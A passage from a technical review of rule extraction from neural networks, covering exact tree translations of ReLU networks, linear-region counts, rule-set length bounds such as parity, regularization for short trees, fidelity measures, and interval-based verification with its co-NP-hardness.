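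Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 problems, using networks with two hidden layers of five units. Fidelity was 100% on all of them. The average number of rules ranged from about 10 to 282, out of 1,024 possible activation patterns, and each rule had between 9 and 11 conditions. The researchers pruned the trees before counting and measured fidelity on sampled or held-out data, so the counts may leave out regions that no example reached.

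One problem was to decide from the red, green and blue values of an image patch whether it shows human skin. C5.0, trained on the network's answers, produced rules such as "blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231". The corresponding exact rule has 11 conditions, one of which is that $2.75 \times \text{blue} - 1.82 \times \text{green} - 0.81 \times \text{red}$ is at most −7.76. The exact tree had fewer rules than C5.0's, 29 on average against 48, and C5.0's fidelity was only 91.9%. But the 29 rules contain about 320 conditions with four numbers each, many of them repeated from rule to rule, whereas the network has only 56 weights and biases. A person who can't understand the network from those 56 numbers is unlikely to understand it from the rules. Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the regions instead, which works for skin color because there are only three features and one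 can be held fixed.

The network is also much more compact than the equivalent rules. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that $M$ units are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves whose questions test weighted sums of the inputs. The leaves can't all be independent because they share the same few weights, and writing out the tree hides this shared structure.

Later work has made the conversion faster without making the trees easier to read. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) cover more types of network and report lower running times and memory use than EC-DT, though image tasks can still be too large. They describe the trees as "possibly too complex to understand" and use them to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output. These contributions give a short summary based on the network's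 actual weights, but they are not a set of rules.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) translates networks into formulas of a logic in which statements can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. One version of "x and y" in this logic has the value $\max(0,\,x + y - 1)$, which is what a ReLU unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes. Applying the logic's axioms can simplify a network without changing any output, and in one example reduces it to a single unit. This might shorten some exact translations, but the formulas still follow the network layer by layer, so a large network that doesn't simplify has a large formula.

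### How many regions there are

With $n$ hidden units there are at most $2^n$ regions, but often far fewer occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit divides the input space with one flat cut, and $n$ cuts through a space with $d$ features produce at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k}$$

pieces. Ten units with two features give at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. With ten or more features, all 1,024 patterns can occur. A network with 100 units and ten features can have about 19 trillion regions.

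Depth can increase the number further. In the two-unit network above, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x_1 + x_2$ goes from 0 to 2. If a second copy of the network receives twice that output in place of $x_1 + x_2$, its output rises and falls twice. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and produce 1,024 straight pieces, whereas 20 units in a single hidden layer can produce at most 21 pieces along a line. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers. But when there are more features than units, a single layer has the higher maximum, according to *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

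These are maximums, and typical networks may be much simpler. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, averaged over the possible weights, the number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units. Exponential growth requires very special weights. This result is less reassuring about the whole input space, because a line through the input space of the 100-unit network crosses at most 101 regions, even if there are 19 trillion in total.

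The number of regions can also exceed the number of rules that a function needs. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two features and six hidden units. Seven of its 64 conceivable patterns occur, but three rules describe its output:

- if $x \le 0$ and $y \ge 0$, the output is 0;
- if $x > 0$ and $y \ge x$, the output is $-x$;
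- otherwise, the output is $-y$.

Stargalla and colleagues find six definitions of "linear region" in the literature, which give counts between three and seven for this network. Under any of these definitions, exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, under similar assumptions, no fast method can come within an exponential factor of the right number or even reliably tell whether there is more than one region. An auditor therefore can't rely on knowing how long an exact translation will be before attempting it.

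Exact translation soon becomes impractical as the network grows. EC-DT took 1.94 seconds for a network with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 and about 24 days for 30. Every ten extra units multiplied the time by about 1,000, close to the $2^{10}$ by which the number of patterns grows. At that rate, 40 units would take about 67 years. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units already gives $2^{64}$ branches.

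Most of those branches would describe inputs that never appear in the data, since a data set with 60,000 examples can reach at most 60,000 regions. Aytekin suggests deleting the unreached leaves and, where the application permits it, treating any input that lands in one as invalid. The pruned translation is exact only for inputs in the remaining regions.

Finding an exact rule for a single decision takes much less computation. A program can run the input through the network, record which units are active, and write out the inequalities for that pattern. Nguyen and colleagues' program does this in 0.0035 seconds on average. The rule has one inequality for each hidden unit, so a network with 1,000 hidden units would give a rule with 1,000 inequalities, and that rule might apply to no other input in the data.

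## Why faithful rule sets grow, and when they stay short

Some of the length in extracted rule sets comes from the method. NN2Rules splits rules because it takes the features in a fixed order, and DeepRED multiplies them by substituting term by term. A better method would remove that length, but the rest comes from the function that the network computes. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

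1. In a given vocabulary, meaning the basic conditions that rules may use, short rule sets can express only a small share of all functions.
2. A trained network may compute a function that no short rule set expresses.
3. A rule set for that network must therefore either grow or disagree with the network on some inputs.

The premise that short rule sets can express only a small fraction of functions follows from counting. With $n$ true-or-false features, each term is one of $2n$ conditions and either continues the current rule or starts a new one, so there are at most $(4n)^s$ rule sets with $s$ terms. For 20 features and 100 terms, that limit is about $10^{190}$, but there are $2^{2^{20}}$ yes-or-no functions of 20 features, a number with more than 315,000 digits. By the same bound, nearly all of these functions need about 166,000 terms or more.

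Only the premise about networks can fail. Counting doesn't support it, because a network is also a short description. A network with 441 weights and biases of 32 bits each has at most $2^{14{,}112}$ possible settings, so networks of this size can't compute most functions of 20 features either. Long rule sets are unavoidable only if networks compute some functions that rules describe badly.

### Parity

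Parity is one such function, with the value 1 when an odd number of inputs are on. If a conjunctive rule for the answer 1 leaves out one input, switching that input in any case the rule covers changes the correct answer to 0, but the rule still applies. A correct rule must therefore mention all $n$ inputs, so it covers a single case. Half of the $2^n$ cases have the answer 1, so the rule set needs $2^{n-1}$ rules of $n$ terms each. For eight inputs that is 128 × 8 = 1,024 terms, the length of the rule set that DeepRED extracted from its XOR network. For 20 inputs it is 524,288 × 20 = 10,485,760 terms.

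A small network with $n$ hidden threshold units can compute the same function. Unit $k$ fires when at least $k$ inputs are on. The output unit sums their outputs with weights +1, −1, +1 and so on, and fires if the sum is above 0.5. If three inputs are on, the first three units fire and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are on, the sum is 0. For 20 inputs, the network needs 441 weights and biases, compared with more than ten million terms in the rule set.

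In the opposite direction, any conjunctive rule set can be turned into a network with one hidden unit for each rule and an output unit that fires when any hidden unit does, as *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* explains. A network therefore never has to be much larger than an equivalent rule set, though the rule set can be many thousands of times larger than the network.

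Parity shows that this can happen, but it is a poor model of what networks usually learn. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* calls it unclear whether networks can learn the parity of many inputs. Networks can learn the parity of eight inputs. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, trained networks of the same shape as DeepRED's handmade XOR network. When DeepRED was given only some of the cases, its rules for these trained networks were right on at most 50% of the others, and more data made them worse. The rules for the first hidden layer depended on most of the inputs, whereas the handmade network combines inputs in pairs.

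Milder versions of the problem are common, as with the single five-of-ten unit that needs 252 conjunctions.

### Length depends on the vocabulary

One sentence is enough to state parity, so the length of a rule set for it depends on the form the rules can take. The table gives the number of terms for several kinds of rules, and the number of questions for the decision tree.

| Form of description | 8 inputs | 20 inputs |
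|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive rules about the inputs | 1,024 | 10,485,760 |
| Decision tree with one input per question | 255 | 1,048,575 |
| m-of-n conditions | 64 | 400 |
| Conjunctive rules with intermediate conclusions | 28 | 76 |
| A condition that means "an odd number of these are on" | 1 | 1 |

The m-of-n version has one rule for each odd number, such as "at least 3 of the 20, but not at least 4". The version with intermediate conclusions has two rules for whether an odd number of the first two inputs are on, two more that combine this result with the third input, and so on. These intermediate conclusions have clear meanings, but the hidden units of a trained network usually don't, so a rule set that uses hidden units may be short and still unreadable.

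Rules for classifying images become long when their vocabulary is limited to low-level features such as pixels. *The Right Direction Needed to Develop White-Box Deep Learning* describes rules that Tran and d'Avila Garcez extracted from a network trained on the MNIST digits. The network was 97.63% accurate and the rules 93.97%, but each rule had 784 conditions, one for every pixel. A person would describe a 7 by its horizontal stroke and its slanted one. Rules with such conditions would be much shorter, but detecting a horizontal stroke is itself a recognition problem. In the extreme case, the vocabulary includes the condition "the network answers yes", and a single rule with only that condition has perfect fidelity but explains nothing.

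Fixing the form of the rules in advance also keeps them short. Alexander and Mozer do this for single units by defining templates, which are patterns of weights that correspond to particular symbolic expressions. They then find the template that best matches a unit's actual weights. For conjunctions and disjunctions, the work grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, without the search through subsets that KT and SUBSET use. A unit that fits none of the templates well still gets the nearest one, so its rule stays short but is less faithful.

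### Exact and average agreement

The parity calculation is a worst-case result because it requires the rules to be right on every input. If an auditor accepts rules that are right on most inputs, the rules can be much shorter. How much shorter depends on the function and on which inputs are common.

If all inputs are equally common, approximating parity with a decision tree is nearly as hard as describing it exactly. At a leaf whose path leaves out even one input, half of the cases have an odd number of inputs on, so the leaf is right exactly half the time. Only a leaf that tests all $n$ inputs is always right, and it covers one case. A tree with $L$ such leaves therefore has a fidelity of

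$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{L}{2^{n+1}} .$$

With 20 inputs, 90% fidelity takes about 839,000 leaves that each test every input.

Suppose that each of the 20 inputs is on only 1% of the time, independently of the others. Usually at most one is on. The rule set "answer 1 if any input is on" has 20 rules of one term each. It is wrong only when a nonzero even number of inputs are on, which happens 1.6% of the time, so its fidelity is 98.4%. The network still computes parity, and an exact rule set still needs more than ten million terms. In the earlier results on Adult Income, about 96% of NN2Rules' exact rules applied to no training example, which suggests that real data can have a similar effect.

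Training can also simplify a function, which shortens the exact rule set. *An Empirical Investigation Into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning* tested networks whose units represent logical "and" and "or", so that they convert exactly into rules. For one artificial problem, the true concept had 16 rules, but the three trained networks had between eight and ten. All three replaced a group of the true rules with one simpler rule, "$f$ and not $i$", which was only marginally worse.

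### Finding a short rule set

Even when a short rule set exists, a program may not be able to find it. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) is an early study of this problem, and a simple argument shows why it is hard. Any conjunctive rule set can be turned into a network with one hidden unit per rule. If the rules together cover every possible input, the shortest description of the network is "always yes". A program that always found the shortest description could therefore also decide whether a rule set covers every input. That question is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

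*Minimal Rules from Decision Forests* looks for the smallest rule that describes when a group of decision trees chooses a given class. This can be very hard even though the rule has to match the trees only on their training data. Simplifying a neural network before extracting rules can also be hard. According to *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), finding the smallest number of hidden units for a ReLU network with two hidden layers is NP-hard even when it has a single input feature.

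These results concern exact minimums, but *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) has one about approximation. It considers functions that a few conjunctive rules describe exactly, where the number of rules may grow very slowly with the number of inputs. If certain pseudorandom generators exist, as many cryptographers believe, no efficient program can learn all such functions from examples with an error of at most 10%, even if its answer doesn't have to be a rule set. The result doesn't cover methods like TREPAN, which can also choose their own inputs.

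All of this concerns the hardest cases. A particular network may be easy to describe, and greedy tree learners often find good short trees. But if extraction produces only a long rule set, an auditor can't conclude that no short one exists.

### Training networks to have short rules

Developers can train a network so that short rules can be extracted from it. González and colleagues tried this on 20 functions of true-or-false inputs, of which 19 were random combinations of "and", "or" and "not" and one was the parity of eight inputs. Their networks had three hidden layers and computed every function perfectly before the changes meant to shorten the rules.

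González and colleagues used two kinds of retraining. One removes connections one at a time, retrains the network after each removal, and restores the connection if accuracy on the training data has fallen by more than one percentage point. The other, polarization, penalizes hidden units whose outputs are far from either end of their range, −1 or 1, and raises the penalty in steps until accuracy starts to fall. They then extracted rules with a version of DeepRED that also prunes the intermediate rules.

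One of their functions is

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_3 \text{ and } x_5) \ \text{ or } \ (x_2 \text{ and not } x_0 \text{ and not } x_3 \text{ and not } x_4 \text{ and not } x_5),$$

which has eight terms. The rules for the original network's layers contain 43 terms, including a five-part rule with 16 terms for a single hidden unit. After polarization and pruning, 16 terms are enough, and no intermediate rule has more than three. Both networks were trained to compute a function with an eight-term description, so the extra length came from how the original network spreads its work over hidden units.

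Removing connections made the intermediate rules much shorter across the 20 functions without a substantial loss of accuracy, but it also spread the hidden units' outputs more evenly over their range. González and colleagues suspect that the remaining units take over the work of the removed ones, so each needs several cut-offs to describe it. When they allowed only one cut-off per unit, accuracy clearly fell for these networks but not for networks that they had also polarized, although those kept more of their connections.

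The retraining also helped the rules generalize. Given a quarter of the possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules from the pruned networks that beat C4.5's on the remaining inputs for 16 of the 20 functions. The performance of rules from the original networks did not differ significantly from that of C4.5's rules. On parity, no variant did better than guessing.

Other methods train the network so that the decision tree extracted from it is short. Tree regularization, proposed by Wu and colleagues in 2018, adds a penalty for the tree's average path length to the training objective. Gradient descent can't use this penalty directly because the tree-building procedure isn't differentiable, so Wu and colleagues train a second network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. According to Schaaf and colleagues, this requires a lot of training time and careful tuning.

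Schaaf and colleagues replaced the estimate with a formula that depends only on the weights:

$$\lambda_1 \sum_l \lVert W_l \rVert_1 \; + \; \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_l \lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \rVert_1 ,$$

where $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of all entries. The sum on the left pushes weights toward zero. A unit in the first layer that keeps only one nonzero weight cuts the input space parallel to an axis, as a decision tree does. The sum on the right pushes the weight vectors of different units toward right angles, so that the units don't all end up using the same few features.

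Schaaf and colleagues compared this L1-orthogonal regularization with no regularization on seven real data sets, using the shortest trees that came with no loss of predictive performance. With regularization, fidelity rose from 81% to 92% on predicting hospital readmission for diabetes patients, from 89% to 94% on survival of the *Titanic* and from 86% to 90% on diabetes diagnosis. It hardly changed on the Adult and mushroom data, where it was already at least 94%.

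Stronger regularization gave shorter trees. Schaaf and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points at each of three regularization strengths and measured how consistent the ten extracted trees were.

| Data set | Average path length | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 2.4 | 98% | 70% |
| Titanic | 4.7 | 93% | 100% |
| Titanic | 7.9 | 91% | 100% |
| Adult | 1.7 | 100% | 82% |
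| Adult | 16 | 98% | 88% |
| Adult | 39 | 95% | 92% |
| Hospital readmission | 3.9 | 100% | 84% |
| Hospital readmission | 16 | 98% | 59% |
| Hospital readmission | 57 | 96% | 87% |

On each data set the shortest tree is also the most faithful, because the regularization has simplified the network itself. But on the *Titanic* data, the ten shortest trees disagree on 30% of the passengers, although each matches its own network almost perfectly. On the mushroom data, very strong regularization produced a tree that splits only on whether the mushroom has an odor. The network's AUC was 0.88, meaning that it ranked a random member of one class above a random member of the other 88% of the time. Schaaf and colleagues say that such a tree is too simple to support meaningful conclusions about the model.

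The L1-orthogonal method also works well only on some problems. On an artificial problem with two features and a curved boundary, it gave small trees with relatively poor predictions. Only tree regularization gave trees that were both short and accurate there. Tree regularization took about 2,842 seconds, compared with 43 for the L1-orthogonal method, and Schaaf and colleagues could get it to work on only three of their eight data sets. As with the retraining of the 1990s, an auditor benefits only if the developer deploys the regularized network.

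### Networks that are formulas

The most direct way to get a short exact rule set is to train a network whose weights already form one. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) does this with Łukasiewicz logic, the logic with degrees of truth from the previous section. Each unit adds its weighted inputs and its bias, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and the bias has a suitable value, the unit computes a logical connective exactly. With $p$ positive and $q$ negative weights, a bias of $1 - p$ gives "and" and a bias of $q$ gives "or", and in both cases the inputs with negative weights are negated. A reader can then write down the formula unit by unit, but still needs some care with "and", because two conditions that are each half true combine to 0.

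Training must push the weights to whole numbers, and Leandro compares three ways of doing so. One is Levenberg–Marquardt, a second-order method, used with connections that add a layer's input to its output. The other two always end with whole-number weights, but many of their units match no connective, so reading them requires an approximation. Levenberg–Marquardt failed to reach whole numbers in all ten attempts on the breast cancer data. Even when the data came from a formula of the right kind, it recovered the formula in only one of ten attempts for one target and five of ten for another.

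In experiments on six public data sets, only one trained network gave a formula without any approximation. It was trained on MONK-3, an artificial task of classifying robots by features such as body shape and jacket color. The formula, "not (body shape or jacket color)", is 97.2% accurate. The average accuracy over ten attempts was 71.4%.

An incomplete rule is a better explanation for the remaining 2.8% than label errors, which Leandro blames. In the standard version of MONK-3, the test set contains all 432 possible robots with correct labels. A robot belongs to the class if its jacket isn't blue and its body isn't octagonal, or if its jacket is green and it holds a sword. The printed formula doesn't give the feature values, but if it refers to octagonal bodies and blue jackets, it leaves out the clause about the sword. That clause matters only for the 12 octagonal robots with green jackets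 and swords, which make up 2.8% of the test set. The formula may describe its network perfectly, but the network has learned only part of the rule.

Accuracy on real data is low. On heart disease, the three methods averaged between 57.0% and 60.7%, and calling every patient in the test set healthy would score 60.7%. The networks in the TREPAN experiments reached 84.5% on a heart disease data set that also had 303 patients and 13 features. Leandro presents a five-feature heart disease formula that is 85.0% accurate. It comes from one of the two methods that always reach whole numbers, yet the paper's table gives that method an accuracy of 60.0% with no variation across ten attempts.

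## What a fidelity score leaves out, and how rules can be verified

On the heart disease task, calling every patient healthy would have scored as well as the best of Leandro's three training methods. Fidelity scores also need to be compared with the score of a rule set that always gives the same answer, because if a network gives one answer most of the time, a rule set that always gives that answer will agree with it most of the time.

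### When one answer dominates

In the ECLAIRE paper's tumor-appearance task, 91.3% of patients have the same tumor type, and all four methods reached a fidelity of 89.3% or 89.4%. A rule that always predicts the common type would agree with the network on every patient for whom the network also predicts that type. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues don't report how many patients that is, but the rule would score below 89.4% only if the network predicted the rare type for more than 10.6% of patients, although only 8.7% have it. The rule may well have been more faithful than any of the four extracted rule sets.

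A rule that always predicts the common type can have high fidelity, but it would be useless to an auditor who wants to know when the network predicts the rare type. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the network predicts the rare type for 90 and a rule set predicts it for 80, with 30 patients in both groups. The two disagree on 60 + 50 = 110 patients, so the rule set's fidelity is 89%, while the constant rule's is 91%. Calculating fidelity separately for the network's common and rare predictions shows the difference. The rule set matches 860 of the 910 common predictions and 30 of the 90 rare ones, whereas the constant rule matches all of the common ones and none of the rare ones.

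Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, puts this into one number. It compares fidelity with the agreement that two models would reach if they gave their answers independently at the same rates, which here is 0.92 × 0.91 + 0.08 × 0.09 = 84.4%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.89 - 0.844}{1 - 0.844} \approx 0.29 .$$

A constant answer always has a kappa of 0, and a perfect copy has a kappa of 1.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use AUC instead, on which a constant answer scores 50%. ECLAIRE's rules scored 77.4% on this task, and the other three methods scored between 72.5% and 74.5%. The researchers conclude from this that ECLAIRE's rules have higher fidelity. But they computed AUC against the patients' true tumor types, so it measures how well the rules predict tumor type, not how well they match the network.

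The same fidelity score can therefore mean different things on different tasks. On Letters, which has 26 possible answers, a constant answer would match the network about 4% of the time, so ECLAIRE's rules capture a good deal about the network with a fidelity of 55.7%. Its rules for tumor appearance, with a fidelity of 89.4%, may capture much less.

### The network's mistakes

If a network has accuracy $a$, its fidelity score is a weighted average,

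$$\text{fidelity} = a\,F_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,F_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $F_{\text{right}}$ is the fidelity on inputs that the network gets right and $F_{\text{wrong}}$ the fidelity on those that it gets wrong. A rule set for a network with 96% accuracy can miss every one of the network's mistakes and still have a fidelity of 96%. MofN's rules came close to this on promoters, where they reproduced only 10% of the mistakes.

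Lal and Mithal measured fidelity separately on the test examples the network got wrong, because people often use extracted rules to find out why a model makes mistakes. The table compares their simplified TREPAN tree with the shorter list from NN2Rules, which keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | TREPAN, all test inputs | TREPAN, network's errors | Shorter list, all test inputs | Shorter list, network's errors |
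|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 85.4% | 94.9% | 85.5% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 93.6% | 90.4% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 98.8% | 98.4% | 87.5% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 96.2% | 95.1% | 38.5% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Some of these error sets are very small. Lal and Mithal don't give their sizes, but the percentages are consistent with 13 errors on Cars, 32 on Nursery and 104 on Contraception. On Cars, the tree would then match the network on 5 of the 13 errors, and the shorter list would match it on 7. A 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 13 runs from 14% to 68%.

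The drop from 95.1% is still too large to be chance. The figures are consistent with a test set of 346 cars, on which the tree and the network disagree 17 times. Eight of the disagreements are among the network's 13 errors, and nine are among the 333 cars it classifies correctly. On Nursery, the tree and the shorter list have almost the same overall fidelity, but the tree matches 28 of the network's 32 errors and the list matches only 17.

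Lal and Mithal argue that a network's errors come from false patterns it learned, or from patterns with too few or too noisy examples. A surrogate learned from the same training data is poorly suited to reproducing either kind of error. The exact translation reproduces every error because it comes from the weights, but the shorter list also depends on the training data, which determine the rules that are kept.

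This doesn't explain why the gap is so much smaller on Contraception and Adult Income. One likely reason is that people with the same recorded features often differ in income or in their use of contraception. The network's usual answer for those features is then wrong for some of these people, and a rule set that has captured that answer will be wrong about them too. In Cars and Nursery, the correct answers follow fixed rules, so each network error is a departure from those rules.

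### Inputs unlike the test data

The shorter list for Adult Income has 99.2% fidelity on the test data, but it wrongly classifies as negative every input that only the 12,249 omitted rules cover. Each omitted rule covers at least one of the 108,864 possible inputs, and the fixed order of features should keep the rules from overlapping. The list therefore disagrees with the network on at least 11.3% of possible inputs, so its fidelity over all of them is at most 88.7%. Many of the inputs on which they disagree may describe hardly anyone, but some could become common if the network were used on a different population.

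Two models can also match on the test data for different reasons. Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, agreement between the models' outputs, from internal fidelity, agreement between the ways they reach those outputs. Suppose a bank's network relies on an applicant's neighborhood, and in the test data nearly everyone in one neighborhood has a low income. A rule about income would then match the network closely, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the network considers income. If high earners moved into that neighborhood, the rule and the network would disagree about them.

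Internal fidelity is hard to measure. Bonasera and Carrizosa describe one common approach, which ranks the features by their importance to each model and compares the rankings. This would reveal the problem in the bank example if the importance scores can tell two closely related features apart. However, they cite earlier work showing that such scores can be misleading for correlated features.

### How much a perfect test result proves

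Suppose an auditor draws $n$ inputs at random and the rule set matches the network on all of them. If the two disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ for which that probability is below 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the largest remaining value is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

If the rules match the network on all 10,000 test cases, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 cases in a million decisions. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million matches. These tests are easy to run because they need only the network's answers, so the test cases don't have to be labeled.

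The limit is weaker for a single rule. A rule that applies to 1% of inputs covers only about 100 of the 10,000 draws, so the network could disagree with it in 3% of the cases it covers. An auditor who cares about that rule should draw inputs that satisfy its conditions, as TREPAN does at each leaf.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that the test inputs came from. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the test, the disagreement rate in use is at most $k$ times as high, so with a $k$ of 100, the limit after 10,000 matches is 3%. If use includes inputs that the test could never produce, no such $k$ exists, and someone could build a misleading surrogate that disagrees with the network only on those inputs.

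Finally, a rule must be tested on inputs that were not used to find it. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) present a tool that learns decision trees over a network's hidden activations and keeps only the rules that have no exceptions in the training data. They applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when CLIP would correctly tell cars from trucks. One rule, with six conditions chosen from 263,168 activations, held for all 277 training images it covered. If those had been new images, the upper limit on the exception rate would be about 1%. On held-out images, the rule was right only 67% of the time.

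Even that figure is no better than the score from always giving the same answer. The percentages that Gopinath and colleagues report imply a test set of 100 images that CLIP classified correctly and 49 that it got wrong, so always answering "CLIP is correct" would be right 67% of the time. Their rule for CLIP's mistakes had no exceptions among 21 training images but was right for only 4 of the 11 held-out images it covered. These results give little support for their claim that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behavior. With so many activations to choose from, a tree can easily find a few that separate 348 training images by chance.

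### Proving a rule with intervals

More samples can lower the limit but never bring it to zero. Verification instead tries to prove that a rule holds for every input that satisfies its conditions. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, described a method for this in the mid-1990s, validity interval analysis. To prove a rule, the program assumes that some input satisfies the conditions and gets the opposite answer, and looks for a contradiction:

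1. It gives every unit an interval in which its output must lie. The input intervals come from the rule's conditions, and the output interval contains only values that contradict the rule's answer. Hidden units start with the widest possible interval.
2. It works forward through the layers. For each unit, it finds the smallest and largest weighted sum that the intervals allow, and narrows the unit's interval accordingly.
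3. It works backward. For each unit, it finds the smallest and largest output that is compatible with the intervals in the next layer, and narrows the interval again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until an interval becomes empty or none of them changes.

Each search in steps 2 and 3 is a linear program, meaning that it maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum under linear inequalities. Standard methods solve such problems quickly. The activation function causes no difficulty as long as it is monotonic, because a range for a unit's output then translates into a range for its sum.

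If an interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy the conditions and get the opposite answer, so the program has proved the rule. To refute a rule, the program can start from the rule's own answer instead. If that leads to a contradiction, every input that satisfies the conditions gets the opposite answer. If neither attempt produces a contradiction, the rule remains undecided, although a single counterexample would refute it.

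The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows how the passes work together. It has $h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and output $h_1 - 2h_2$. The rule to verify is that if both features are between 0 and 1, the output is above −0.1. The program assumes the opposite, that the output is at most −0.1.

| Round | Range of $x_1 + x_2$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | What the assumption then requires |
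|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | $h_1 \le 1.9$ and $h_2 \ge 0.05$ |
| 2 | 1.05 to 1.9 | 1.05 to 1.9 | 0.05 to 0.9 | $h_1 \le 1.7$ and $h_2 \ge 0.575$ |
| 3 | 1.575 to 1.7 | 1.575 to 1.7 | 0.575 to 0.7 | $h_1 \le 1.3$ |

In the third round, $h_1$ would have to be at least 1.575 and at most 1.3, which is impossible, so the rule holds. With one forward pass, we could conclude only that the output is between −2 and 2.

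The method can also fail to prove a correct rule. Consider three ReLU units that compute $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$, $h_2 = x_1 - x_2 + 1$ and $h_3 = x_1$, with both features between 0 and 1. The output $h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3$ is always 1. But the program treats each layer of weights separately and passes on only the interval for each unit, which is 0 to 2 for $h_1$ and $h_2$ and 0 to 1 for $h_3$. These intervals allow $h_1 = h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = 1$, which would make the output −2, so the program can't prove even that the output is above 0.5. No input produces that combination, because $h_3 = 1$ means that $x_1 = 1$, and $h_1$ is then at least 1.

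Thrun acknowledges this limitation. One remedy is to divide the conditions into smaller ranges. In the example, splitting each feature's range into seven equal parts gives 49 boxes, and the program can prove the rule for each of them. This makes the proof longer, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features.

Thrun also used the method to find rules. His program started from a single input and widened the ranges of input values a little at a time, for as long as it could prove that the network's answer stayed the same. He suggests that candidate rules could come from a decision tree learner instead, which would let an auditor check rules from other extraction methods. The program needs the network's weights, so an auditor who can only submit inputs can't use it, even though Lal and Mithal class the method as pedagogical.

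In Thrun's main experiment, a network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints, and the rules described which joint angles would keep the tip above the table. One rule set only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1% of all configurations. Covering the remaining configurations took far more rules.

| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
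| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun also wrote that 11 rules cover more than half of the space, which doesn't fit these figures. The rules became very specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, and because that boundary is curved, no finite number of them covers the whole space. Each rule agrees with the network wherever it applies, but a short list leaves much of the space undescribed. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact, accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

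### Why checking a rule can be hard

A better program could settle the undecided cases, but probably not quickly for every network. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, found that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for four types of rule: conditions on single features (which he calls propositional rules), oblique rules, m-of-n rules and monotonicity rules, such as "if income rises and debt falls, the score doesn't fall".

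A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Here "no" means the rule fails. Wurm's short proof is a list of which units are active and which of the rule's inequalities hold. Once these are fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine whether an input with that pattern exists. "Complete" means every problem in co-NP can be converted efficiently into this one, so a fast method for checking rules would solve all of them quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

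The hardness comes from a conversion of 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The formula consists of $q$ clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Wurm builds a network that evaluates the formula, using the function $f$, which clips a number to between 0 and 1 and takes only a few ReLU units:

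1. For each variable $x_i$, one unit computes $f(2x_i - 1)$, which stands for "$x_i$ is true", and another computes $f(1 - 2x_i)$, which stands for "$x_i$ is false". At least one of them is always 0.
2. For each clause, a unit adds the three matching values and clips the sum to at most 1.
3. The output unit adds up the clauses, subtracts $q - 1$ and replaces a negative result with 0.

If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, entering it as ones and zeros makes every clause 1, and the output is $q - (q-1) = 1$. If no assignment does, rounding any input between 0 and 1 to zeros and ones gives an assignment that fails at least one clause. The three units that feed that clause are 0 for both the rounded and the original input. The other clauses add up to at most $q - 1$, so the output is 0.

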